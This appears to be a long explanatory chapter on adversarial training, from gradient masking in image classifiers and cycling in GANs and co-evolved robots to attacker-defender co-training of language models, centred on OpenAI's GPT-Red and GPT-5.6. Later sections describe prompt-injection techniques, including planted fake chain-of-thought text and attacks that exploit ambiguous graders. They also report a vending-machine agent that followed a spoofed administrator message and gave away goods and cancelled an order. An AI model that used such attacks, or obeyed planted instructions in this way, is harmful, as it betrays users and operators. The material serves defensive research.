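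Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined an ImageNet classifier trained on a single-step attack similar to FGSM. They attacked it in three ways: with the original single step, with a small random step before the gradient step, and with changes computed on other models without using the target's gradients. The table gives error rates, so lower is better for the defender. The last column shows results for their own method, explained below.

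| Attack | Ordinary model | Single-step training | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| Single step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| Random step, then single step | 80.0% | 64.8% | About the same as single-step training |
| Most successful attack copied from other models | 51.2% | 40.8% | 34.0% |

Single-step training seemed to have almost solved the problem, until the attacker took one small random step first. The transfer ratio is about 0.3 for both of the other attacks. A further test shows that the training had weakened the attack itself, even when it was aimed at another model. Changes computed on the trained model fooled a different, undefended classifier 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for changes computed on the ordinary model.

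Tramèr and colleagues describe this as a second, "degenerate" solution to the training problem. In the intended solution, no allowed change produces a high loss. In the degenerate one, such changes exist but the attack fails to find them. Both solutions give a training loss near zero.

Their response, *ensemble adversarial training*, trains the model partly on attacks made using other models whose weights stay fixed. The model in training can't weaken those attacks, so it has to learn to resist them. The worst error rate under attacks copied from other models fell from 40.8% to 34.0%, and a larger model trained this way came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition. Adding attacks from a third outside model cut the error by only another 0.6 points, so the gain seems to come mainly from separating the attacks from the model in training, and less from their variety.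 The method left the model about as vulnerable as before to an attacker who could compute several gradient steps on it directly.

Many researchers mistook gradient masking for robustness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on masking. Some used operations that have no gradient, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. The three researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training with PGD, one of the two defenses that did not depend on masking, had 47% accuracy under their attacks.

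Athalye and colleagues also list signs of masking, such as a one-step attack beating a multi-step one, or an attacker without access to the model beating one with access. Random guessing may also find weaknesses that a gradient search misses, or the success rate may stay below 100% even when the attacker can make changes of any size.

### Changes that training never covered

The min-max objective guarantees robustness only to perturbations in the set S. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Training with ε = 8/255 covers small changes to all of them at once, but not a large change to ten of them, even though that would leave 99.7% of the numbers unchanged. The model could solve its training problem perfectly and still have no protection against large changes to a few numbers.

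Athalye and colleagues note that training on the first kind gives only limited protection against others. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, add that the standard benchmarks leave out sparse changes, which alter a few numbers a lot. They also varied the size of the change on CIFAR-10, limiting the overall change instead of the change to each number, and 17 defenses moved at least five places in the ranking. A defense that looks best at the usual size may therefore be mediocre at another.

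### What carries over to language models

A developer who patches a language model also trains on what one attacker finds, so the loss can again fall without any change in the worst case. The shortcut the model is most likely to learn is to recognize a surface feature of the attacks that is unrelated to the harm, such as a habit of phrasing, an unusual length or a fixed format. Attackers with memory produce many such features, such as the crime-novel framing that Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker settled on.

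Once a model has learned to refuse a cue that most training attacks share, it can learn little more from those attacks, even if it hasn't learned to recognize harm. Suppose 95 of 100 training attacks use a fictional frame, and the model correctly refuses each attack with probability p. With the usual loss, −log p, and a simple choice between refusing and complying, each example pushes the model towards refusal with a strength of 1 − p. At first p is 0.5, so each attack pushes with a strength of 0.5. Once the model has learned to refuse fiction, p for the framed attacks might be 0.99, and the push from each only 0.01. Those 95 examples then barely change the model, although it may have learned nothing about harm.

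The five attacks without the frame still push at 0.5 each, for a total of 2.5, compared with 0.95 for the other 95 combined. A few unusual attacks can therefore outweigh many common ones. Ordinary conversations in the training data help too, but only if some of them contain the cue, because training doesn't penalize a model for refusing all fiction if the model never sees harmless fiction.

MetaSecAlign's results in the last section fit this account but don't prove it, because the search that beat the model was also a stronger attack than the templates it had trained on. A direct test would keep the harmful request the same and change only the frame, length or format, then put the same frame around harmless requests. A model that relies on the cue should comply with some of the unframed harmful requests and refuse some of the framed harmless ones.

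Relying on a cue can be reasonable when the attacker can't easily hide it, as with the strings of random tokens in the Beam Search attacks on Gemini. A fictional frame is a less reliable cue because the attacker can replace it with almost no effort.

Something like gradient masking could also happen in text. Most prompt attacks don't use gradients, but many rely on some measure of progress. AutoDAN-Turbo, for example, learns from rises in the judge's score. If a patch replaced a range of half-helpful replies with one standard refusal, the scores would stop varying and could no longer guide the search, even if a working prompt still existed. Strategies developed on another model might then work better than those developed on the target, much as attacks transferred from another model did better than the single-step attack in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment.

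The risk depends on how the developer trains. In adversarial training of image models, the attack usually runs again on every batch, so the model can learn to weaken it. Many language-model patches use stored prompts, which don't change as the model learns. As in ensemble adversarial training, the model then can't weaken the attack, but it can still learn to rely on cues in the prompts. Training against a live attacker carries both risks.

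The comparison with image models fails at the set S, because no one has agreed on such a set for prompts. Image researchers can define an allowed change with a single number and be fairly sure that the correct label stays the same. Rewording a prompt, however, can change what the user is asking for, and a request inside a story may or may not deserve the same answer as the plain version. Every new style of attack on a language model may therefore fall outside the set, which is a special case for image models.

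The two studies also differ in how they measure the worst case. Wong and colleagues could compute it exactly for small networks that read handwritten digits. At a small ε, their FGSM-trained network scored 97.53% under PGD and 96.8% against every allowed change, so PGD overstated its accuracy by less than one percentage point. This method can't handle larger image models. Scionis and colleagues instead take the best result from a large pool of attacks, and they note that a high score against any fixed set of attacks could mean that the defense is strong or that the attacks are weak.

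Language-model developers have no exact figure for robustness, even for a small case. Researchers recognised catastrophic overfitting because they could test with PGD as well as FGSM. Without PGD, 86.7% accuracy under FGSM would have looked like a success. A developer who has patched a chatbot can compare the training attacker only with the strongest other attacker available, and if both fail, they may have missed the same weakness.

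## Why do two learners that adapt to each other go in circles?

An attacker and a defender can each keep getting better at beating the other without either improving overall. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors, so after three replies the players are back where they started. Each new strategy beats the previous one, but against all three strategies it wins once, loses once and draws once, just as the first one did.

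Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, call this *intransitive superiority*, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. They study it in simple number games, where they can compare how well a player seems to be doing with how good it really is.

For example, suppose each player is a pair of numbers. Two players compare only the position where their numbers are closest, and the player with the larger number wins. Then (2, 9) beats (6, 8) because 9 is larger than 8, and (3, 6) beats (2, 9) because 3 is larger than 2. If a player's true quality is the sum of its numbers, quality has fallen from 14 to 11 to 9, although each player beat the one before. And (6, 8) beats (3, 6), so the cycle can start again. Bucci and Pollack prove in *Focusing versus Intransitivity* that a large class of problems with two adapting sides closely resembles such games.

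### Small steps can also lead in circles

Most neural networks don't jump to the best reply. They take small steps that improve their results a little, but this doesn't prevent cycles.

In the function f(x, y) = xy, the defender controls x and tries to minimize f, while the attacker controls y and tries to maximize it. For example, y could measure how much the attacker prefers fictional framing to technical language, and x could measure how much more easily fiction gets past the defender than technical language does. Negative values mean the reverse. The attacker gains when x and y have the same sign. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither side can gain by changing only its own value.

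If both sides take a gradient step of size η at the same time, the new positions are

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx.

Each step is an improvement against an opponent who stays put. The defender's step alone changes f by −ηy², and the attacker's alone changes it by +ηx². But the squared distance from the equilibrium after both steps is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

because the two terms in 2ηxy cancel. The players therefore spiral outwards. With η at 0.1, they complete a circle about every 63 steps, and after 100 steps they are about 1.64 times as far from the equilibrium as when they began. As the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on generative adversarial networks explains, infinitely small steps would keep them circling forever at the same distance.

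Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, compare this with two other ways of taking steps. In alternating updates, the second player sees the first player's new position before moving. In *extrapolation*, both players work out where an ordinary step would take them, compute the gradient there, and use it to move from their original positions, so each in effect responds to where its opponent is about to be.

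| Update | Effect on the squared distance | Distance after 100 steps, with η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Multiplied by 1 + η² at each step | 1.64 times the original |
| Alternating | Stays within fixed limits | Within about 5% of the original |
| Extrapolation | Multiplied by 1 − η² + η⁴ at each step | 0.61 times the original |

Alternating updates never reach the equilibrium, but the average of the positions they visit approaches it. Averaging doesn't work for simultaneous updates, because their spiral grows too fast.

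Not every game behaves this way. If each side also has a small penalty for extreme positions, making the function xy + 0.05x² − 0.05y², simultaneous steps with η at 0.1 shrink the distance as fast as extrapolation does in the original game. But *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) shows that cycles also occur in a broad class of more complicated games, where the players can even settle at points that aren't equilibria.

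### Forgetting in generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator, G, turns random noise z into fake images. The discriminator, D, estimates the probability that an image is real. In the original version, training seeks

min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real image. Ideally, the fakes end up with the same distribution as the real images, and the discriminator can only guess.

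Suppose half of the real images show cats and half show dogs, but the generator produces only cats. The discriminator can do well by treating most cats as fake. The generator then does better by switching to dogs, and the discriminator adjusts. If the discriminator forgets what it learned about fake cats, the generator can go back to cats. The generator makes only one kind of image at a time, although it makes both over the whole run. This is a shifting form of the mode collapse seen earlier in red-teaming attackers.

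Practitioners usually train GANs with alternating updates, according to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021). In the xy game, alternating updates stop the learners from spiraling, but they still circle. Researchers have therefore tried several kinds of memory.

**Remembering past weights.** *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) adds a penalty to each player's loss,

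‖θ − (1/t) Σ θ[i]‖²,

where θ is the player's current weights and θ[i] its weights at step i. The penalty pulls each player towards the average of its own past positions. With this *historical averaging*, the players found the equilibrium in small games where ordinary gradient descent went into long orbits. Those games had only a few variables, so they are weak evidence about large networks.

Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, instead let training run as usual and kept a separate running average of the weights. In the simple game, the average still circles the equilibrium, but averaging over a longer period makes the circles smaller. On several image collections, the averaged networks scored better on standard measures of image quality.

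*Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016) uses a network called a refiner to make computer-generated images, such as eyes, look real. The paper warns that a discriminator trained only on the latest images may stop detecting old flaws, which the refiner can then reintroduce. So half of the refined images in each discriminator training batch come from the current refiner, and half come from a buffer of older ones. After each iteration, new images replace a random part of the buffer. The refined eyes looked much more realistic than the originals, though that result reflects the whole method and not just the buffer.

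This kind of buffer also loses old images. If it holds B images and b/2 new ones replace old ones at each iteration, an image stays for 2B/b iterations on average. A buffer of 10,000 images that takes in 50 new ones per iteration keeps an image for about 200 iterations. If the refiner takes 2,000 iterations to return to an old flaw, the buffer will have almost no examples of that flaw left.

**Remembering past opponents.** *Fictitious GAN* (Ge, Xia and colleagues, 2018) trains the generator and the discriminator each against a mixture of the other's earlier versions. The paper proves that the average output of all the generators eventually has the same distribution as the real data, but any single generator may still produce only one kind of image, such as cats.

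### Cycles between predators and prey

In competitive co-evolution, two populations of programs evolve by competing with each other. The programs that win most often reproduce with small random changes.

Nolfi and Floreano describe a clear case of cycling in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*. They evolved neural networks to control two simulated robots, a predator with a camera and a prey that could move twice as fast but sense only nearby objects. Each population had 100 members and evolved for 100 generations. The researchers scored each robot against the best opponents from the previous ten generations.

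Counting wins in each generation could not measure progress, because the opponents kept changing. A steady win rate might mean that both sides were improving equally fast or that neither was improving. A *master tournament* instead matched the best robot from each generation against the best opponents from every generation. Averaged over ten runs, later robots scored no higher than earlier ones.

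The robots were switching between a few strategies:

1. When the prey stayed still near a wall, predators learned to chase it.
2. When predators chased, the prey learned to keep moving fast.
3. When the prey kept moving, predators learned to wait for it to come close.
4. When predators waited, the prey could safely stay still again.

In the best run, the prey discovered fast movement in generation 21, abandoned it 15 generations later, and rediscovered it in generation 58. The robots trained against opponents from only the last ten generations. That memory was shorter than the gap of about 22 generations without fast movement, and it didn't stop the cycle.

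A red-teaming system could go through the same four steps if there were two styles of attack and the defender kept forgetting one of them. After every patch, the attack success rate of the latest attacks would fall. To find the cycle, the developer would have to save each version of both sides and run every attacker against every defender, as in a master tournament.

### Losing contact and specialising too much

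*Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) reviews other ways co-evolution fails. One is *disengagement*, where one side becomes so strong that contests no longer show which members of either population are better. Suppose players are single numbers and the larger number wins. If all the attackers are above 70 and all the defenders are below 30, a defender at 29 loses as often as one at 5. Selection can't favour the better defender, so both populations drift at random.

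An attacker that learns from its successes has the same problem when none of its attacks succeed, as happened to Lee and colleagues' PPO + Novelty attacker. Cartlidge's remedy is to stop giving the stronger side the highest score for winning every contest, so that the weaker side keeps winning some. This reduced disengagement in both simple and complex tests, but it means deliberately accepting a somewhat weaker opponent.

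*Overspecialisation* is closer to the problem of overfitted patches. In Cartlidge's example, a population of tennis players faces opponents who react slowly, so it evolves to hit the ball harder and harder. The players lose accuracy, agility and stamina, so an all-round opponent can beat them.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. They evolved an opponent for each of 294 human-written programs, using the language model GPT-4.1 mini to suggest changes. Of the human programs, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved program, but the average evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of the 294. The lower figure is the relevant one for a developer who deploys a single patched model.

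Kumar and colleagues then evolved programs over many rounds, each time against champions from earlier rounds. The new programs got better against 317 human programs that they had not trained against. When training covered up to ten past champions instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77%.

The programs became more general however many past champions they faced, even when they faced only the latest one. But every round also used all the old champions as starting material for new programs, so even the runs against only the latest champion had a memory, in effect. The result therefore doesn't show that memory is unnecessary.

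### Three ways to train against the past

Rosin and Belew proposed the **hall of fame** method in the 1990s. After each generation, the system saves a copy of the best member of each population. It scores new members against both current opponents and a sample of the saved ones. A strategy that beats current opponents but loses to old ones is therefore less likely to spread.

Nolfi and Floreano tried having each robot face ten opponents drawn at random from all previous generations, instead of from the last ten generations. This required no more contests, and performance in the master tournament now rose steadily. The robots used the same types of strategy but kept refining them instead of switching.

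The method has no general guarantee, and it weakens the pressure to beat current opponents. By generation 100, a random sample of ten past opponents will include only about one from the last ten generations. If the attacker has just discovered something important, the defender will rarely train against it.

In **fictitious play**, an older method from game theory, each player records everything its opponent has played and chooses the best reply to the whole record. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If the record contains one rock and one paper, paper earns 0.5 on average, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the player chooses paper. As paper becomes more common in the record, scissors eventually becomes the best reply, and later rock does. The player still cycles through all three moves, but each move's share of the record approaches a third.

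These shares converge to an equilibrium if there are two players, each has a finite number of strategies, and one player's gain is always the other's loss. The latest strategy may not converge, so a developer would have to deploy a random mixture of past defenders, instead of only the newest one, to benefit from the guarantee. Attack and defense also don't exactly fit the condition that one player's gain is the other's loss, because a defender has to stay helpful as well as safe.

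**Double oracle.** This method uses the record more selectively:

1. Give each player a small set of strategies.
2. Play every strategy against every opposing one and enter the results in a table.
3. Find the equilibrium of this smaller game, which tells each player how often to use each of its strategies.
4. For each player, search all possible strategies for the best reply to the opponent's mixture.
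5. Add the replies to the sets and repeat. Stop when neither player can do better than it already does.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with only rock. The best reply is paper, so both add it. With just those two moves, the equilibrium is to always play paper. Scissors beats paper, so both add scissors. With all three moves, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No reply beats that mixture, so the method stops.

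Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues note in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in such two-player games. In the worst case, which occurs here, it must first list every strategy. That is easy with three strategies but infeasible when every possible prompt is a strategy.

Their own method, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), makes the idea usable in larger games. Each strategy is a trained neural network, reinforcement learning finds an approximate best reply, and simulated games fill in the table. The developer can choose any rule for weighting past opponents, so several older methods are special cases of PSRO.

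| Method | Opponents in the next round of training | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated best reply | Only the latest | None; it can cycle forever |
| Hall of fame | Current ones and a sample of past champions | None |
| Fictitious play | All past ones, equally often | The average converges, under the conditions above |
| Double oracle | Past ones, in equilibrium proportions | Reaches an equilibrium in finite two-player games |
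| PSRO | Past ones, weighted by any rule | Depends on the rule and on the quality of the replies |

Equilibrium weights can themselves cause overfitting. Lanctot and colleagues point out that these weights may be zero for opponents that play badly, so a new strategy never learns to handle the situations those opponents create. They therefore give every past opponent a minimum share of the training games. This protects against weak opponents that behave unusually, but the new strategy gets less practice against strong ones.

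### What a memory of past opponents can't provide

Suppose an attacker has used only fiction and technical language. If the developer keeps every attack and trains the defender on all of them, the defender is unlikely to forget how to resist fiction while it learns to resist technical language. But the record contains no attacks in a rare language, so the defender's score against past attackers will be the same whether or not it can resist such attacks.

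The hall of fame has this limit because it only changes how often old opponents return. Nolfi and Floreano saw a sign of this when they gave the prey a camera. Ordinary co-evolution then improved both sides without cycling. Robots from the hall of fame scored even higher in the master tournament, but when the researchers matched robots from the two methods against each other, ordinary co-evolution came out ahead in three of four comparisons. Results varied widely between runs, so that advantage is uncertain, but the higher tournament scores clearly didn't mean that the hall of fame had produced better robots.

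Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, use this result to distinguish getting better against the opponents a population has already faced from being better against possible opponents in general. They recommend testing the winners of one run against the winners of other runs, which have faced different opponents.

Double oracle searches beyond the record for a best reply, but its guarantee depends on that search covering every possible strategy, which no search for prompts can do. If a PSRO system's attacker runs out of new strategies, as Llama-2-7B apparently did in AutoDAN-Turbo, the system could appear to have reached an equilibrium even though a more capable attacker might break the defender immediately.

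Training against past opponents can still help against new ones. One program that Kumar and colleagues evolved this way beat or tied with about 85% of the human-written programs it was tested on, none of which it had seen in training. But that success depends on how much the new opponents have in common with the old ones, and separate runs may not add much variety. When they started 96 runs from different programs, the champions became more alike in how they performed against human opponents, even though their code stayed as varied as before.

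## What happens when language-model attackers and defenders train together?

The predators and prey in the last section cycled through the same strategies when they trained only against recent opponents. Developers now train language-model attackers and defenders together in a similar loop. The largest published example is OpenAI's GPT-Red, which avoided the simplest kind of cycling. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to harden GPT-5.6, which resists prompt injections far better than earlier OpenAI models did. It is less clear how well GPT-5.6 would resist an unrelated attacker, because GPT-Red and related attackers also generated most of the tests.

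### How both sides learn

Co-training usually means reinforcement learning on both sides. The attacker writes a prompt x, the defender writes a reply y, and a judge gives them the rewards r_A and r_D. In the simplest version, training moves the two sets of weights in these directions:

attacker: (r_A − average r_A) · ∇ log p_A(x)

defender: (r_D − average r_D) · ∇ log p_D(y)

Here ∇ log p is the change in the weights that would make the text more likely. Prompts and replies with above-average rewards become more common, and those with below-average rewards become rarer.

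With this rule, neither side learns much once one is far ahead. Suppose a successful attack earns the attacker 1 and the defender 0, a failed attack earns the attacker 0 and the defender 1, and the system averages each side's rewards over several attempts at the same request. If every attempt fails, each side's rewards all equal their average, so both updates are zero. The variance of the rewards is p(1 − p), where p is the attack success rate, so it is 0.25 when half the attacks succeed and about 0.01 when 1% do. This is the reinforcement-learning version of the disengagement that Cartlidge described.

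One way to keep the contest even is to use the same model for both roles. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a system in which a model alternates between attacking and defending while another language model judges the results. General skills the model learns in one role are available in the other. But if it never produces a certain kind of attack, it also never trains to defend against it.

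The paper proves that if this game reaches an equilibrium, the defender will reply safely to any prompt. The defender can always reply safely by refusing. If some prompt still led to a harmful reply, the attacker could gain by switching to that prompt, so the game would not be at an equilibrium. But as the last section showed, two learners may circle an equilibrium without reaching it. A real attacker also can't try every prompt, so training may settle while a prompt that leads to a harmful reply remains undiscovered.

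A defender that refuses everything would also satisfy the guarantee, so designers have to reward helpfulness too. AdvGame, from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-Cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), uses separate attacker and defender models and gives them goals that aren't exact opposites. Its judge compares pairs of outputs instead of scoring each one alone. In principle, this helps when one side is ahead, because the judge can still rank two failed attacks by how close they came to succeeding.

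Self-RedTeam's defenders did better on safety benchmarks than defenders trained against a fixed attacker, and its attackers wrote more varied prompts than attackers trained against a fixed defender. Co-training doesn't reliably keep an attacker's prompts varied, though. Tava's attackers lost more than a third of their original variety even though they trained in turns with a defender.

### GPT-Red's training loop

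OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that the company used to find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent. GPT-Red extends the idea to many kinds of task. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5's weights and trained GPT-Red with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models.

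Most of the training concerns prompt injection. The researchers took ordinary tasks that OpenAI already used for training, such as searching the web, answering email or writing code, and gave the attacker control of one small part of each. It might be able to edit a single search result or the body of one email, but never the user's own instructions. Each round has seven steps:

1. The system picks a task, a set of files and a defender model.
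2. It chooses where the attack will go and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send a password to an outside address. The attacker usually also sees the user's latest message and the text it will alter.
3. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and submits a final version. The system discards the trial runs.
4. The system checks that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
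5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it reached its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Step 6 prevents the defender from winning by always refusing. Refusal is always safe in a contest over harmful requests, but here the user has asked for something legitimate, so a defender that stops work whenever it sees a suspicious email fails the task.

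GPT-Red has two kinds of memory during training. Its weights carry experience from one round to the next. Within a round, it can save drafts in files, read how the defender reacted and write programs that test many variations. In one example, it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

Wallace and colleagues measured the value of this short-term memory in an untrained attacker. With the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded more often when it could learn from each query before making the next than when it made each one independently. The advantage was largest when it had many queries.

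For some tasks, a program determines the winner, so the attacker can exploit the program instead of the defender. In one case, the defender was told never to use symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often use ambiguous cases like this. A defender that trains on many of them could learn to refuse reasonable requests.

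The jailbreak tasks have their own filters, which reject any attack that already contains the forbidden material and only asks for, say, a translation of it. They also reject attacks that don't look like plausible conversations. A language model then scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer, so the attacker can get partial credit.

### Did the two sides go in circles?

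In one of the researchers' smaller runs studying the method, the attacker's success rate rose and fell repeatedly. The attacker would find a strategy that worked, the defender would learn to resist it, and the rate would drop until the attacker found another. Simple attempts to override the rules appeared early, and more elaborate attacks, including the *fake chain of thought*, appeared later. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In this attack, a search result or other outside text imitates the defender's reasoning, and the defender mistakes the planted conclusion for its own.

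The same rises and falls would appear if the two sides were cycling through a few old strategies. To check for this, Wallace and colleagues saved versions of both models during training and tested attackers against defenders from different stages, much as Nolfi and Floreano did in their master tournament. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. If the attacker had been forgetting old skills as it learned new ones, some later versions should have done worse against early defenders.

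This is good evidence against simple cycling by the attacker, at least on the one type of task tested. It is weaker evidence about the defender, which could improve overall and still lose its resistance to a particular old attack. All the opponents also came from the same run, so the test lacks the comparison between separate runs that Miconi and Channon recommend.

The researchers also trained some attackers against fixed defenders. These attackers did well mainly against the model they had trained against, and they were more likely to settle on a few strategies. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, but the direction of the effect is consistent with Self-RedTeam's results.

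A further experiment tested how co-training affects the defender by comparing defenders trained against three attackers: an untrained language model, the same kind of model with the ability to test its attacks, and an attacker that learned during training. The third attacker produced the most robust defender, and did so fastest. But five of the six sets of attacks that OpenAI uses for this kind of test come largely from its own automated attackers, most of them trained. A defender that had practised against a trained attacker would have an advantage on these tests, so the experiment may overstate how much better it would resist other people's attacks.

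### One defender or many

Training early versions of GPT-Red alongside a single defender didn't prevent mode collapse. Wallace and colleagues found that adding more defenders helped, especially when they were robust to different attacks. An attack that works on all of them is then hard to find, so the attacker does better by testing for each defender's own weaknesses.

In the earlier example with three models, attack A worked only on the first model, where it succeeded 90% of the time, and attack B worked half the time on all three. An attacker that couldn't tell the models apart therefore favoured B. An attacker that can make a few trial queries can use A on the first model and B on the other two. This raises its average reward from 0.5 to (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.63, so it has a reason to keep both attacks.

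To see whether GPT-Red had learned to do this, the researchers trained an early version against nine defenders with fixed weights. They then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many still worked, but some didn't, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to its opponents.

The same result could be a problem for a developer who wants to patch a tenth model, because a new model may learn very little from an attack that exploits a quirk of one old model. Other evidence suggests that this is only partly a concern. When the researchers replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against OpenAI models it hadn't trained on, the attacks still worked, though up to twice as often on the earliest models. Another research group independently discovered the fake chain of thought, so outsiders could also find at least one of the main weaknesses that GPT-Red found.

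The diversity of the final attacker's attacks remains uncertain. Wallace and colleagues read the attacks and describe them as strongly diverse, even within a single task, but they don't report a measure of diversity like the ones Tava and Beutel and colleagues used. They also say examples or general guidance can steer the attacker towards other strategies.

### How strong is GPT-Red?

The value of GPT-Red's tests depends on its strength as an attacker, because stopping a weak attacker is little evidence that a patch works. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on tasks from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI reports in its announcement that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the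 human competitors when it had to write an attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could query the target.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people at everything. The scenario, the goal and the place to put the attack were all fixed in advance. People might think of scenarios or types of attack that the competition didn't include.

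In another exercise, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 attacked a coding agent in ten new scenarios, trying to get it to leak data. Both could choose which scenario to work on next and carry lessons from one to another, so they had a longer-term memory in addition to their weights. They did about equally well on the easy scenarios. On the harder ones, GPT-5.5 stopped making progress while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Since both had the same kind of memory, the difference probably comes from GPT-Red's training.

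OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real system, an AI-run vending machine in its office built by Andon Labs. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red sent the live agent a message that appeared to come from an administrator. The agent then cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. This is a single case, but it shows that attacks developed in simulation can work on a live system.

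### What the tests of GPT-5.6 held out

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against defender models up to GPT-5.5, and only afterward added its attacks to the training of GPT-5.6. As in Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble adversarial training, GPT-5.6 therefore couldn't weaken the attacker it was learning to resist.

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on attacks and tasks held out of its training. In one test, they measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. In others, they held out one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding, where the model works with files and other software tools. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests.

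The table converts all the main results into attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Could the attacker search against GPT-5.6? | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injections | Tasks | GPT-Red | Yes | 0.05% |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Probably only the individual attacks | A related attacker | No | 4.1% |
| Stronger attacks, new tasks and agentic coding | Attacks, tasks or a whole area | GPT-Red | No | 11% to just under 50% |
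| New attacks on the competition's scenarios | Tasks and goals | GPT-Red | Yes | Below 4% |
| Human attacks from the competition | Tasks and attackers | People attacking older models | No | 0% |

The largest improvement is on fake chain-of-thought attacks. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, which uses this technique, whereas GPT-5.1 had never trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker. The result shows that OpenAI fixed a serious known weakness, but not whether GPT-5.6 would resist a technique that GPT-Red hasn't found.

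GPT-5.6 did much worse on the harder tests, which covered stronger attacks and new areas. This is partly because the researchers chose some of these attacks for having worked unusually well. Some errors also come from ambiguous tasks or scoring mistakes, so even a perfect model would score below 100%. But GPT-5.6 failed on as many as half of the attacks in some tests, which shows that it has not learned to resist everything GPT-Red can produce.

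The 0.05% attack success rate in OpenAI's announcement is very low, but it is an average over attempts, and an attacker can try many times. If each attempt independently had a 0.05% chance, an attacker would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. At 4% per attempt, the limit OpenAI gives for the competition's scenarios, 17 attempts would give an even chance. Real attempts aren't independent, though. Successes probably cluster on a few tasks, so attackers would succeed quickly on those and need many more attempts on most others.

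GPT-Red's search against GPT-5.6 is still a stronger test than most patched models have faced. When Google reran its attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best method still succeeded more than half the time, while GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. The two tests used different tasks, attackers and scoring.

A low success rate for GPT-Red could still mean that it was repeating strategies that no longer worked. It could adapt its attacks within an attempt, but it had been trained only against GPT-5.5 and older models. Continuing its training against GPT-5.6, or training a fresh copy of GPT-5.5 to attack GPT-5.6, would show how much of the drop comes from outdated experience. Wallace and colleagues don't report either experiment, but they expect more robust models to help train stronger attackers.

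### Progress from one model to the next

It is also hard to tell how much of GPT-5.6's robustness came from GPT-Red, because OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker on several previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the technical paper or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, gives scores for successive models on two sets of known prompt injections. One set uses connectors, which link the model to services such as email, and the other uses stronger attacks through web search and other tools. GPT-5.6 Sol is the largest version of GPT-5.6.

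| Model | Connector attacks resisted | Attacks through search and other tools resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

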